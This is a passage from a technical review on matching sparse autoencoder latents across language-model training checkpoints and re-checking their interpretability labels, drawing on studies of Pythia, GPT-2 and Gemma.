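Once a split is found, the parent's label should stay in the record, but no child should inherit it as a finished label. A reviewer can look at the children together under the old label and note what distinguishes each from the others. This is probably quicker than labeling the same number of unrelated latents. If one child accounts for nearly all of the parent's activation, the reviewer can start with the tokens that activated the parent but do not activate this child. If those tokens have nothing in common, this child can probably keep the old label. For a merge, the reviewer starts with both old labels and checks whether one description covers them. The project's statistics should count splits separately from deaths and births.

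### Writing a latent as a combination of others

A more flexible approach is to describe each latent as a combination of several latents in the other dictionary. Li did this for SAEs trained on Pythia-70M from different seeds. He approximated each decoder vector of one SAE as a sum of positive multiples of a few decoder vectors from the other, and did the same for the encoder rows. This gives a sparse map between the two dictionaries.

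Li tested the maps on attribution graphs, which estimate how strongly each latent at one layer influences each latent at the next. A score of 1 means that the map reproduces one SAE's graph exactly from the other's, and a score of 0 means that it does no better than predicting no influence. Sparse maps scored 0.57, compared with 0.22 for one-to-one matching. For every pair of SAEs, the sparse maps also beat random maps with the same number of connections. Only 20% of the decoder vectors could be fitted with a single vector from the other SAE.

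So two dictionaries can share much more information than their one-to-one matches suggest. But the size of the gap may be specific to these briefly trained SAEs, because few of their latents had a close counterpart in another seed.

A sum of old decoder vectors doesn't provide a label for a new latent, because it doesn't describe when the latent is active. In an example from Leask and colleagues, a small dictionary might have one latent for "blue" and another for "square", while a larger one has a latent for "blue square". The new latent's decoder vector could be almost exactly the sum of the other two, but the latent is inactive on blue circles and red squares, so "blue", "square" and "blue or square" would all be wrong labels for it.

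They also trained a second SAE on the decoder vectors of a GPT-2 dictionary to break the dictionary's latents into simpler parts. The parts of a latent for Albert Einstein included scientists, famous people, astronomy, "German", electricity and words starting with a capital E. A reader might guess Einstein from this list. But the parts of a latent for the Android operating system were mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities, which would suit Apple's iOS at least as well.

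When Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini such lists, it picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the four wrong options were random latents, so the test didn't require it to tell similar latents apart. Such a list could give a reviewer a useful first guess, but the latent still needs a new label based on the text that activates it.

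## How often matches break between real checkpoints

Seed comparisons measure how many matches fail when the model stays the same. In a real training run the model changes too, but few researchers have counted the failures in that setting because most avoid matching. *Learning to Read Out*, for instance, fitted 32 separate SAEs to successive versions of Pythia-160M's unembedding matrix, but only as a baseline for its joint dictionary. The separate SAEs were much less sparse, and their latents had no shared numbering.

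Stecher and colleagues did match separate dictionaries, and theirs is the most detailed count so far. They trained a TopK SAE on each of four layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M at steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000. They matched latents one-to-one, required an activation correlation of at least 0.5, and included only latents active on at least 0.5% of the 20,000 sample tokens. At the last checkpoint of Pythia-160M, 2,408 of the 196,608 latents in the four dictionaries met this activity threshold, so the results describe only the most active 1.2%.

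### Births and deaths

A latent without a match at the previous checkpoint counts as a birth, and one without a match at the next checkpoint counts as a death. Stecher and colleagues count these events by token, so a new latent that is active on 500 of the 20,000 tokens adds 500 birth events. Their totals for the four layers, in thousands, are:

| Steps | Births, 160M | Deaths, 160M | Births, 410M | Deaths, 410M |
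|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,000 | 1,288 | 225 | 1,414 | 306 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 154 | 77 | 287 | 115 |
| 10,000 to 143,000 | 91 | 366 | 82 | 136 |

By these figures, births per training step fell 75-fold from the first interval to the second in the smaller model and 44-fold in the larger one. Stecher and colleagues put the drop at about 40-fold and conclude that most of the reorganization happens in the first 1% of training.

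Part of the drop in the rate per step comes from the longer interval between checkpoints. The second interval is nine times as long as the first, so if every comparison produced the same number of accidental breaks, the rate would fall ninefold even if the model had not slowed down. Births per comparison are a fairer measure, and they fell about eightfold in the smaller model and fivefold in the larger one. The four comparisons in the last row average only about 23,000 and 21,000 births for the two models. The slowdown is therefore real, but less abrupt than the drop in the rate per step.

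The first comparison is also a special case because the model at step 0 has random weights, so most of what it learns by step 1,000 will look new. Pythia has ten saved checkpoints between those two steps, but Stecher and colleagues used none of them, so their data can't show whether births came in a burst by step 100 or steadily up to step 1,000. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) provides some independent support for the general timing, since it uses a joint dictionary and does not depend on matching. It found that most features begin to form around a specific point in training and that more complex ones emerge later.

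### How many lineages reach the end

Stecher and colleagues also sorted the latents active at step 1,000 by the entropy of their activity, which is high for latents that are active on a wide range of tokens and low for narrow ones. They then calculated what share of each quarter had a lineage lasting to step 143,000:

| Model | Broadest quarter | Narrowest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 43% | 0.6% |
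| Pythia-410M | 38% | 0.4% |

If these figures are right, someone who labeled the dictionary at step 1,000 would lose nearly all the labels for narrow latents by the end of training but keep a good part of the labels for broad ones.

A second result looks much less favorable. Stecher and colleagues call a lineage persistent if it is stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. They found 51 persistent lineages in Pythia-160M, 37 of which already existed at step 1,000, and 49 in Pythia-410M, 29 of which already existed at that step. Of the 51 in Pythia-160M, 37 were present at all six checkpoints.

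The 37 and the 43% do not fit together. Pythia-160M had 3,198 active latents at step 1,000, so the number of survivors in the broadest quarter alone should be

$$0.43 \times \frac{3198}{4} \approx 344.$$

A lineage that runs unbroken from step 1,000 to step 143,000 is by definition present at all six checkpoints, so all 344 such lineages should be among the 37.

The paper defines the quarters in two ways, but neither solves the problem. The main text divides up all latents active at step 1,000, while an appendix divides up only those born by then, which could be a smaller group. But if at least one latent in the narrowest quarter survived and the survivors are 0.6% of that quarter, it must contain at least 154 latents. The broadest quarter is the same size, so 43% of it is at least 65 latents. For Pythia-410M, the same calculation gives at least 84 survivors, although the model has only 49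 persistent latents in total.

The birth counts also suggest that many more lineages survive than the 43 that Stecher and colleagues report as present at five or more checkpoints. Each active latent fires on at least 100 of the 20,000 tokens, so the 91,000 birth events after step 10,000 can come from at most 910 latents. If every latent without a match counts as a birth, about 1,500 of the 2,408 latents active at the end must have lineages going back to step 10,000 or earlier.

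The most likely explanation is that the persistent latents were selected more strictly than the paper's formal definition requires. One table caption adds that a persistent latent is "root-level", which elsewhere in the paper means that its activity contains that of at least ten other latents, and that its decoder vector sharpens steadily during training. If these criteria applied, 51 would count only a special group, not all the latents whose labels might last. But this is a guess, so the share of latents active at step 1,000 that lasted to the end could be either 1.2% or at least 11%. Spread evenly over five comparisons, that is a match rate of about 41% or at least 64% per comparison. More of the paper's own numbers support the higher figure.

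Knowing at step 1,000 which labels will last would be useful. Stecher and colleagues trained a classifier to use latents' activity at that step to predict which would persist, and it ranked a persistent latent above another latent about 80% of the time. But because persistent latents are so rare, its 37 most confident picks included only 4 of the 37 latents that persisted. A reviewer who labeled just those picks would mostly have labeled latents that did not persist.

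The persistent latents also may not be the ones a reviewer most wants to keep. A language model labeled the 51 in Pythia-160M, 32 of them with reasonable confidence. Those 32 respond to text such as word endings, discourse connectives and legal boilerplate. The other 19 respond mostly to encoding errors, fragments of Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters, and similar noise.

### How much of the breakage is noise

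The SAEs in this study had very little training. Stecher and colleagues describe 4,000 batches of 64 tokens, or 256,000 tokens, although an appendix gives the total as 128,000. Paulo and Belrose used about 30,000 times as many tokens to train SAEs on the same model. With 32 of the 49,152 latents active per token, each latent would activate an average of 167 times over 256,000 tokens. Brief SAE training lowers the match rate even when the model has not changed, so many of the reported births and deaths may result from the short training rather than from changes in the model.

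A same-checkpoint match rate would show how many, but Stecher and colleagues do not give one. They repeated their analysis with three more seeds for Pythia-160M and two for Pythia-410M, and the number of persistent latents varied by at most 12%. The number therefore seems fairly stable, but two seeds could each produce about 50 persistent latents and share none of them.

Noise could also explain part of the gap between broad and narrow latents. In 256,000 training tokens, a latent active on 5% of them has 12,800 training examples, and one active on 0.5% has 1,280. Gerasimov and colleagues found that even when the model is unchanged, the latents that fail to recur across seeds are mostly rare ones. The activity threshold can also exclude a narrow latent whose behavior has hardly changed, such as one active on 105 tokens at one checkpoint and 95 at the next, while broad latents are never close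 to the threshold.

A lineage that breaks by accident still loses its label, but the survival figures depend on these particular dictionaries as much as on Pythia. A project with well-trained SAEs should see fewer breaks, so 43% and 0.6% are not reliable forecasts for it.

Inglis reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Sparse Features Through Time*, an earlier four-week project for a 2024 course on AI alignment. He compared SAEs from different checkpoints of Pythia-70M and reported that features could be matched successfully, and that simpler features appeared before more complex ones. Some latents certainly can be matched, and a modest number of good matches is enough to study the order in which features appear. Reusing labels requires more matches, because the savings depend on how much of the dictionary can be matched.

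### Starting each dictionary from the last one

Xu and colleagues tried to prevent breaks instead of counting them. Their method, SAE-Track, starts each SAE from the previous one's weights, which also saves a lot of computing. In one Pythia-410M example, they trained the first SAE on 300 million tokens, the next four on 5 million each and the remaining 52 on 15 million each. The total was 1.1 billion tokens, compared with 17.1 billion if every SAE had needed 300 million.

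The drawback is that a break no longer looks like one, because only a latent's top passages reveal whether it still responds to the same thing. Xu and colleagues give four examples from one layer of Pythia-410M:

| Top passages at step 0 | Top passages at step 143,000 | Their name for the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| "firm" in several senses | "firm" in the sense of a company | Maintaining |
| "ignorance" | "Function" in program code | Shifting |
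| "Cataldo", "Catalonia", "Catalyst" | Spanish names such as Luis and Fernando | Shifting |
| An assortment including "infrastructures" and "Kimberling" | "compelling" and "credible" | Grouping |

If labels stayed with the same latent numbers, a latent for functions in program code would still carry the label "ignorance". A reviewer would notice this mistake immediately. A mistake with the "firm" latent is harder to notice because the latent is still active on the same word. The first version of the paper lists it as an example of a latent that maintains its meaning, but a later version uses it to show how a word with several meanings can lose all but the most prominent one.

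The change in the "firm" latent was also gradual. At step 0, three of the six passages printed for it were about companies. Somewhere between steps 5,000 and 11,000, four were, with "have a firm mattress" still among the six, and by the end all six were. Comparing neighboring checkpoints might not have revealed an alarming change at any point.

Xu and colleagues describe SAE-Track as a tool for study, not for engineering evaluation, and they do not present it as a way to keep labels valid. They write that strictly tracking the latents found at the start of training is impractical because features merge, saved checkpoints are too far apart, and the features an SAE selects depend partly on chance. They also ran the method in reverse, from the final checkpoint backward, and saw the same overall trends. This is good evidence that the trends don't depend on the direction of training, but it does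 not establish that an individual latent would have the same history in both directions.

### Activation patterns settle before decoder vectors

Both studies found that what a latent responds to stabilizes before the direction of its decoder vector does. In Stecher and colleagues' study, the persistent latents' activations at step 1,000 already correlated strongly with their activations at step 143,000. Their decoder vectors at step 1,000 were almost as unrelated to those at step 143,000 as random vectors would be, and moved toward their final directions over the rest of training.

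The activations of persistent latents look stable partly because of how the latents were selected. A latent counted as persistent only if it passed an activation-correlation test at successive checkpoints. However, the selection did not require the decoder vectors to be unstable.

Stecher and colleagues tested how much the change in direction matters by replacing the persistent latents' decoder vectors in the final SAEs with their vectors from step 1,000. The old vectors worked no better than switching the latents off. In Pythia-160M, they increased the model's prediction loss by 0.96 nats, while switching the latents off increased it by 0.90. In Pythia-410M, the increases were 0.61 and 0.52 nats.

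They interpret this as a long calibration, in which each latent's role is fixed early and training then adjusts the direction in which it acts. But restoring the old encoder rows also worsened results, by 0.58 nats in the smaller model and 0.44 in the larger one. If only the decoder side had needed adjusting, restoring them should have done little harm. The old encoder rows and decoder vectors would both fail if the whole activation space had moved, as it did between McCann's two Pythia-70M checkpoints. Some of the decoder vectors may also have been poor from the start, because the SAEs trained only briefly.

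That last objection applies less to the result from Xu and colleagues, because their SAEs inherit the previous decoder vectors, which should help keep the directions stable. The directions still drifted after the latents' meanings had settled, and stabilized only late in training.

This makes uncorrected decoder cosine a poor score for tracking latents from early training. With a threshold of 0.7, it would reject most of the persistent latents between step 1,000 and the end, even though their activation patterns lasted. It should do better between neighboring checkpoints late in training, when directions move less. So using activation correlation instead matters most for early checkpoints.

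### When a whole layer breaks at once

In layer 11 of Pythia-160M, the last of the four layers that Stecher and colleagues studied, nearly all the latents disappeared between steps 80,000 and 120,000:

| Step | Active latents | Average length of activation vectors | Largest single activation | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 838 | 83.9 | 105 | 191 |
| 40,000 | 578 | 93.9 | 138 | 85 |
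| 80,000 | 612 | 62.0 | 108 | 84 |
| 120,000 | 39 | 98.8 | 15.3 | 28 |
| 143,000 | 37 | 108.0 | 15.0 | 13 |

The effective rank estimates how many directions the activations really use. If $p_i$ is the share of the variance along the $i$-th principal direction, it equals

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big),$$

which is 13 when the variance is spread evenly over 13 directions. In a space of 768 dimensions, that is very few.

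With only 39 latents left, at most 6% of the previous 612 could have a match under any rule or threshold. Another passage in the paper gives the earlier count as about 426, which would raise this limit to 9%. Since 32 latents must be active on every token, the last 37 were active nearly all the time, so a label for one of them would hardly distinguish one text from another.

There is good evidence that the model caused this break. The last three columns of the table come from the model's activations, without an SAE. Stecher and colleagues also trained an SAE for this layer on 1.28 million tokens, which they describe as ten times the usual amount, and found 38 active latents instead of 37. The other three layers showed no comparable collapse. In Pythia-410M, the last layer they examined still had around 580 active latents at the end.

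This does not show that the model lost several hundred features. Its overall validation loss kept falling during the same period. Replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction did more harm than replacing them with their average, so the activations must have contained information that the SAE failed to capture. The longer training run ruled out only one cause of that failure. A different type of SAE, or a different scaling of the activations, might have recovered more latents.

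Such a failure is easy to detect before matching begins, by inserting the SAE's reconstruction into the model and measuring the loss, and by tracking the size and effective rank of the activations across checkpoints. Effective rank alone is not enough, because the SAE for layer 11 of Pythia-410M still worked when the layer's effective rank fell to 6. If the reconstruction fails, it is sensible to suspend label reuse for that layer and keep the old labels on file, because recording hundreds of latent deaths would give a false picture of the model.

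Xu and colleagues found a different kind of collapse in a small GPT-2 model. Very early in training, nearly all its activation vectors pointed in almost the same direction, which disrupted SAE-Track at around that stage. The collapse was severe in only one of the models they tested, and they recommend relying on checkpoints after it. Labels from before the collapse would need to be checked again.

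### How breaks add up along a lineage

Even a high match rate between neighbors can leave few lineages intact by the end. If 90% of latents match at each comparison and every break is independent of the others, the share that survives six comparisons is

$$0.9^6 \approx 0.53.$$

Seven checkpoints, the number in the Pythia study, are enough for this. With twenty comparisons, only 12% would survive.

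But breaks are not independent, mainly because some latents are much more likely to break than others. The least reliable latents drop out at the first few comparisons, and the lineages that remain are sturdier than average. The seed comparisons in GPT-2 by Gerasimov and colleagues give an idea of the size of this effect. Suppose that their stable latents (52%), intermediate ones (38%) and unstable ones (10%) recur in any new dictionary with probabilities of 98%, 60% and 2%. The average match rate is then 74%, and if all latents were alike, six comparisons would leave 16% of them. With the three groups kept separate, the result is

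$$0.52 \times 0.98^6 + 0.38 \times 0.60^6 + 0.10 \times 0.02^6 \approx 0.48.$$

Three times as many lineages survive, and nearly all of them belong to the stable group.

If 90% of latents match at each of six comparisons, between 40% and 90% of the original lineages could survive all six. The figure is 90% if the same tenth of the original latents fails every time, and 40% if a different tenth fails each time. Multiplying the match rates gives 53%, but the true figure is probably higher because latents that have already matched several times are likely to match again. A project should count its lineages directly instead.

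Breaks can also share a cause, as they did in layer 11. No average match rate from the first 80,000 steps would have predicted the collapse there. One layer can lose almost all its lineages while its neighbors lose few, so lineages should be counted separately for each layer.

Many accidental breaks can be repaired. Suppose a feature persists in the model, but the third checkpoint's dictionary has no latent for it. The lineage ends there, and when the latent returns at the fourth checkpoint, it counts as a birth. Comparing each dictionary with the previous two, instead of only the previous one, would preserve the lineage. If every dictionary independently omits a given latent 10% of the time, strict chaining preserves 53% of lineages over six comparisons, while chaining that can skip one checkpoint preserves 87%. No method could preserve more than 90%, because the final dictionary also omits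 some latents.

These figures again treat all latents alike, so the gain in practice is likely to be smaller. Searching two dictionaries also makes coincidental matches more likely, so the shuffled comparison used to set the threshold should include both searches.

### Choosing the spacing

When a separate dictionary is trained for each checkpoint, using closer checkpoints only partly helps in following latents. The model changes less over a shorter interval, but every new dictionary breaks some matches by accident, however close the checkpoints are.

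A simple model makes the tradeoff visible. Let $s$ be the share of latents whose features the model really keeps from the start of a period to the end, let $b$ be the same-checkpoint match rate, and let $k$ be the number of comparisons. If breaks are independent, the share of surviving lineages is about $s\,b^k$. Take $s = 0.8$ and $b = 0.9$:

| Comparisons over the same period | Surviving lineages |
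|---|---|
| 1 | 72% |
| 3 | 58% |
| 6 | 43% |
| 12 | 23% |

Each added checkpoint brings another dictionary in which a latent can be missing. It doesn't reduce the loss of matches caused by changes in the model, because the model changes by the same amount over the whole period. Differences between latents would make this effect smaller, as they did in the GPT-2 example, but would not reverse it.

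Latents that change gradually are an important exception. Such a latent may pass every test between closely spaced checkpoints but fail a single comparison across the whole period. Close spacing then produces a longer lineage, which isn't necessarily good for the labels. The "firm" latent is an example, and a break would have alerted a reviewer to its new meaning.

For this reason, the number of dictionaries and the choice of comparisons should be separate decisions. A project can train dictionaries at many checkpoints to see when latents appear. If it also compares each new latent directly with the originally labeled one, the label depends on one long comparison rather than a dozen short ones.

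SAE-Track's schedule is a reasonable starting point for choosing checkpoints. In the Pythia-410M example, Xu and colleagues used every available checkpoint up to step 22,000 and then one every 5,000 steps. Their SAEs inherit weights, so adding checkpoints takes little compute and breaks few matches. With separate dictionaries, it makes sense to use fewer checkpoints, but still to space them closely early in training, when most births occur, and further apart later.

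Researchers can also choose checkpoints adaptively, starting with widely spaced ones and comparing the match rate across each interval with the same-checkpoint rate. If the difference is no larger than the variation between pairs of seeds, more SAEs in that interval would probably add more noise than information. If the difference is large, an SAE at the midpoint shows which half contains most of the change. Pythia has a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, so if the collapse in layer 11 was sudden, about six halvings would have located it between two neighboring checkpoints. That search could have used activation statistics instead of additional SAEs.

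An interval can be halved only if the intermediate checkpoints still exist. A team following its own training run should therefore save checkpoints much more often than it trains dictionaries, especially in the first few thousand steps.

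## Checking that the old label still fits

A match means that two latents are similar by some measure, whereas a label is a claim that a latent is active on a certain kind of text. A match is good evidence that the old label still fits, because a latent that is active on nearly the same tokens as its predecessor will usually fit the same label. It isn't proof, partly because errors add up. Suppose the old latent was active on 100 tokens of a sample, and its label correctly describes 90 of them and no other text. The new latent is also active on 100 tokens, 80 of them the same. The label then describes only 70 to 80 of the new latent's tokens, depending on how many of the ten it originally missed are among the 80 shared tokens.

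The old label is still a fair summary if the other 20 to 30 tokens have nothing in common. But if they are all program code, for example, the latent has a second meaning that the label leaves out. A similarity score is the same in both cases.

In *Position*, an earlier version of their paper on consistency, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue that if researchers could reliably match latents, they could reuse and refine old interpretations instead of starting again with every SAE. Reusing labels only saves work if checking a label takes much less effort than writing one, so most of the checking has to be automatic.

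### Detection and fuzzing

In the automatic check, a language model called the scorer receives the old label and a set of passages, and predicts from the label alone where the new latent is active. Paulo and colleagues introduced two common versions of this test.

In detection, the scorer decides whether the latent is active anywhere in each passage. In fuzzing, each passage has some tokens marked, and the scorer decides whether those are the tokens on which the latent is active. With the label "the word *firm*", detection would present "she joined a law firm in Boston" without marks, while fuzzing would mark either "firm" or another word such as "Boston".

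The usual score for detection is the balanced accuracy,

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{active passages judged active}}{\text{all active passages}}+\frac{\text{inactive passages judged inactive}}{\text{all inactive passages}}\right),$$

and fuzzing uses the same formula with correctly and incorrectly marked passages. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average, and so does a scorer that always gives the same answer.

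Fuzzing and detection catch different mistakes. Suppose a latent responds to "of" in the names of universities, but its label is just "the word *of*". The label can do well in fuzzing, because the scorer easily rejects passages in which other words are marked. It does badly in detection, because nearly every passage contains "of". But a label can pass detection by naming the right topic without identifying the right token, so it is best to run both tests.

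Paulo and colleagues compared the scores with human ratings of 81 labels. The rank correlation was 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.59 for detection. These correlations are high enough for sorting thousands of labels, but too low to settle a doubtful case without a person checking it.

Labels in normal use often score well below 1. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports median accuracies of 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing. Scores also vary widely between labels. In examples from Paulo and colleagues, a label for feminine pronouns and nouns scored 0.95 in detection and 0.88 in fuzzing, while a vague label for nouns that refer to people, places, ideas or concepts scored 0.68 and 0.56. A fixed pass mark of 0.9 would reject most labels even for the latents they originally described, so the check has to compare a label's score on the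 new latent with its score on the old one.

Neither test suits a label that describes what a latent does to the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found a latent that makes the model write words associated with reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description. Its detection score was only 0.6. For such latents they propose intervention scoring, in which the model generates text with and without a change to the latent. The score is higher if the scorer finds the label more likely after reading the text generated with the change. This is the right test to repeat at the new checkpoint when the old label describes an effect on output.

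### Which passages to use

The test passages should come from text that neither the labeler nor the matching procedure has used. A pair of latents chosen for its high similarity score on one sample will tend to score lower on other text.

The active passages should cover the whole range of activation. Paulo and colleagues rank a latent's active passages by strength, divide them into ten equal groups and take ten passages from each. They add 100 passages on which the latent is inactive.

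Using only the passages that activate a latent most strongly to write or test its label can mislead. The labels that Paulo and colleagues based on these passages did worst where activation was weak, and a test on only the strongest passages would have missed this. Similarly, between checkpoints, a latent might keep its strongest passages but start responding moderately to an unrelated kind of text, and a reviewer who reads only the top 25 passages would see no change.

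Weak activations are hard to predict from any label. For example, when the Arabic-script latent from Bricken and colleagues activated weakly, it was mostly on other text. A poor score in the weakest groups is therefore not a reason to reject a label if the old latent scored equally poorly there. Ten passages per group are too few to draw conclusions about each group, since the share judged correctly can easily be off by 15 percentage points. Combining the groups into strong, medium and weak thirds gives steadier results.

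Inactive passages need as much care, because randomly chosen ones are usually too easy to tell apart from active ones. For example, a new latent might respond to "firm" only when it means a company, while the old label is "the word *firm*". Every active passage contains the word and hardly any of 100 random inactive passages do, so the scorer classifies nearly all the passages correctly. The label scores close to 1 even though it is too broad.

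Now replace half of the inactive passages with ones on which the old latent was active but the new one is not, such as "hold firm" and "a firm mattress". The scorer gets all 50 of these wrong, and the score falls to about

$$\frac{1}{2}(1+0.5)=0.75.$$

The active passages should likewise include some that activate the new latent but not the old one, to test whether the new one has become broader than its label. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that the way they choose inactive passages in their tests needs further work.

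Finding enough active passages can be difficult. In 10 million tokens of web text, about 30% of the latents in a 131,000-latent SAE for Gemma 2 9B were active no more than 200 times, and 15% were never active. With text closer to the SAE's training data, these shares fell to 15% and 1%, so the test text should resemble the training text. If a latent still has too few active passages, its label should count as unchecked.

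### Comparing the old and new scores

Small differences between the two scores mean little. With 100 active and 100 inactive passages and an accuracy of 75% on each, the standard error is about 3 percentage points for each score and about 4 points for the difference between them. A drop of up to 8 points could therefore easily be chance.

Scoring both latents on the same passages is more precise. In detection, the scorer sees only the label and the passage, so one answer can be used for both latents. If both latents are active on a passage, or both are inactive, the answer is right for both or wrong for both. If only one latent is active, the answer is right for exactly one of them. Let $n_{\mathrm{old}}$ be the number of passages on which the answer is right only for the old latent, $n_{\mathrm{new}}$ the number on which it is right only for the new one, and $N$ the total number of passages.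 The drop in ordinary accuracy is then

$$\frac{n_{\mathrm{old}}-n_{\mathrm{new}}}{N}.$$

The drop in the label's accuracy depends only on the passages where the two latents disagree. Suppose they disagree on 30 of 200 passages, and the label is right for the old latent on 24 of these and for the new one on 6. The accuracy then falls by 9 points. If the label fitted both latents equally well, a split this uneven would occur in only about one in 700 tests. With a split of 15 to 15, the accuracy would not fall, and the disagreements would probably have little to do with what the label describes.

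These comparisons lead to four outcomes:

| Label's score on the old latent | Label's score on the new latent | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| High | About as high | Reuse the label |
| High | Clearly lower | Send the latent to a reviewer |
| Low | About as low | Write a new label, because the old one was already poor |
| Low | Clearly higher | Reuse the label and correct the old latent's record |

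A reviewer should first see the passages where only one of the latents activates. In the "firm" example, these passages would all use the word in senses other than a company, so the reviewer could quickly narrow the label to "the word *firm*, meaning a company".

As with similarity scores, the comparison should be with the latent that a person originally labeled. Otherwise, a label's score could fall by 0.03 at each of ten checkpoints, from 0.90 to 0.60, without failing the test.

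It also helps to score the label on the second-best match. If the label scores just as well there, it is too vague to tell the two latents apart, so a good score on the chosen match is weak evidence that the match is correct.

A person should still occasionally check labels that pass. Someone who sees the old label first may tend to accept it, so reviewers should describe a random sample of the accepted latents before seeing their labels. This sample can be the same size as the one used to set the threshold, about 150 latents.

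### Do matched latents get similar labels?

Song and colleagues provide the most direct evidence from a language model. They trained two TopK SAEs with different seeds on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, each with 16,384 latents, and paired the latents one-to-one by decoder cosine. For each latent in the comparison, GPT-4.1 wrote a description based on the ten passages with the strongest activations, out of 100,000 texts. GPT-4.1 then rated how similar the two descriptions in a pair were, from 1 to 10. Song and colleagues divided the pairs into five groups by cosine and averaged the ratings for 20 pairs from each group:

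| Decoder cosine | Average similarity of descriptions | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 to 0.11 | 1.71 | 0.2% |
| 0.11 to 0.20 | 2.19 | 1.9% |
| 0.20 to 0.34 | 3.27 | 6.0% |
| 0.34 to 0.58 | 4.12 | 8.7% |
| 0.58 to 1 | 8.28 | 83.3% |

The ratings rise steadily with the cosine, with by far the largest jump to the last group. In one pair with a very low cosine, one latent's description was about mathematical markup and the other's about the start of code blocks in Go and Rust. Pairs with high cosines often had almost identical descriptions, such as two about phrases that refer to future events. This is good evidence that a match usually preserves the general meaning of a label, and that a label should not be carried over to a partner with a low cosine.

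It doesn't show which threshold is safe. The last group contains 83% of all pairs and covers every cosine from 0.58 to 1, so pairs just above the usual threshold of 0.7 could score much lower than the average. An average of 8.28 also doesn't rule out complete failures, because up to 19% of the pairs could have scored 1 if all the others scored 10.

On the other hand, 8.28 may be close to the highest score one could expect, because even two descriptions of the same latent can differ. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Semantic Regexes* by repeatedly describing the same GPT-2 latents from different random samples of activating text. One common ordinary-language method gave identical wording 12.2% of the time, and another never did. Their own method, which uses formal patterns of words and categories, did so 33.6% of the time. Different wording can have the same meaning, so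 the descriptions disagreed less often than these figures suggest. Song and colleagues give no rating for two descriptions of the same latent, which would have shown how much of the gap between 8.28 and 10 comes from this variation in wording.

Labels for the same latent can differ in wording, so comparing a new label with the old one is a poor way to check a match. Testing the old label directly on the new latent's passages avoids this problem, and it can use passages from the whole range of activation instead of only the top ten.

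Both SAEs in this experiment were also trained on the same finished model. Song and colleagues say they did not test changes in the underlying model, so the result does not yet cover two checkpoints. Across checkpoints, two latents with a low cosine may deserve the same label if the activation space has moved, and two very similar latents may need different labels if the model has learned to separate two senses of a word. It would be a fairly small project to repeat the experiment on successive checkpoints, with a rating for two descriptions of the same latent as a baseline.

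### Do matched latents have the same effect?

In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (November 2026), Karl Li tested matches by removing latents instead of describing them. Li trained five SAEs with different seeds in each of three settings, using the vision models DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li then sampled 128 latents from each SAE and paired each latent with its match in each of the other four, for 2,560 pairs per setting. For each pair, Li removed the contributions of the latent and its match separately and compared the resulting changes in the model's output. As with the layer error, a pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change.

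| Setting | Pairs that passed | Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 | Share of those that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6, 6,144 latents | 304 (12%) | 512 | 59% |
| SigLIP, layer 11, 6,144 latents | 1,057 (41%) | 1,338 | 79% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, 3,072 latents | 1,790 (70%) | 2,016 | 89% |

When Li shuffled the matches, so that each latent got another latent's partner, none of the 4,608 pairs passed, which suggests that the original matches capture a real correspondence between latents. Every unshuffled pair that passed had encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7, but many pairs with such cosines failed, including 208 of 512 in the first setting.

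In another check, Li copied each SAE, kept all its decoder vectors and moved the encoder rows to different latents. Each latent and its copy then had a decoder cosine of exactly 1 but responded to different parts of the images. None of the 640 pairs passed. Matching on decoder vectors alone would have given every copy its original's label.

Li also wanted to test whether latents that pass keep their names. The names came from a public collection of photographs in which people had outlined objects. A latent received the name of an object category if that category covered at least half of its activation on each of two sets of images. In the three settings, only 3, 11 and 50 of the 640 sampled latents received a name, which was too few for the planned comparison.

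Where both latents in a pair had names, the names agreed in all 201 pairs that passed and in 29 of the 30 that failed. This is only weak evidence that labels survive when effects differ, because the pairs come from just a few latents, each counted several times, and latents that respond to a single kind of object are probably the easiest to match. We can infer little from these results about the more than 90% of latents without a name. The results also come from images and from different seeds on one model, so they are only indirect evidence about labels in a language model during training.

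### Faults that a reused label inherits

Even if an old and a new latent match in every comparison, the label can be wrong for the new latent because it was already wrong for the old one.

Labels often include unnecessary detail. Boggust and colleagues asked 24 AI experts to read descriptions of latents and write phrases that would or would not activate them. One latent responded to forms of the phrase "expected to", but its description added that the phrase often indicates anticipation or prediction. One participant therefore assumed that a sentence merely mentioning the phrase would not activate the latent, but it activated the latent strongly. A scorer could make the same mistake. For 9 of the 12 latents in the study, participants did as well or better with shorter formal patterns than with these descriptions. Short descriptions can also mislead, as with a pattern for "musician" on a latent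 that responds to the names of famous musicians. When a reviewer corrects a label, it is worth deleting any detail that the active passages don't support.

A label can also be right about a concept but wrong about how widely it applies. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, studied this in Gemma 3 27B with 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian is useful for such a test because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic script, and software can convert one into the other without changing a word. Karne chose latents that were active at the end of both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, and whose automatic labels described content instead of wording. The miss rate is the share of cases in which such a latent was inactive on another version of the same sentence:

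| Layer | English, reworded | Russian | Serbian, Latin script | Serbian, Cyrillic script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the average miss rate for Serbian was about four times the rate for reworded English. For example, one latent was active on three versions of a sentence about a Polish skier but not on the Serbian Cyrillic version, a gap that its label, "Olympic athletes", didn't indicate.

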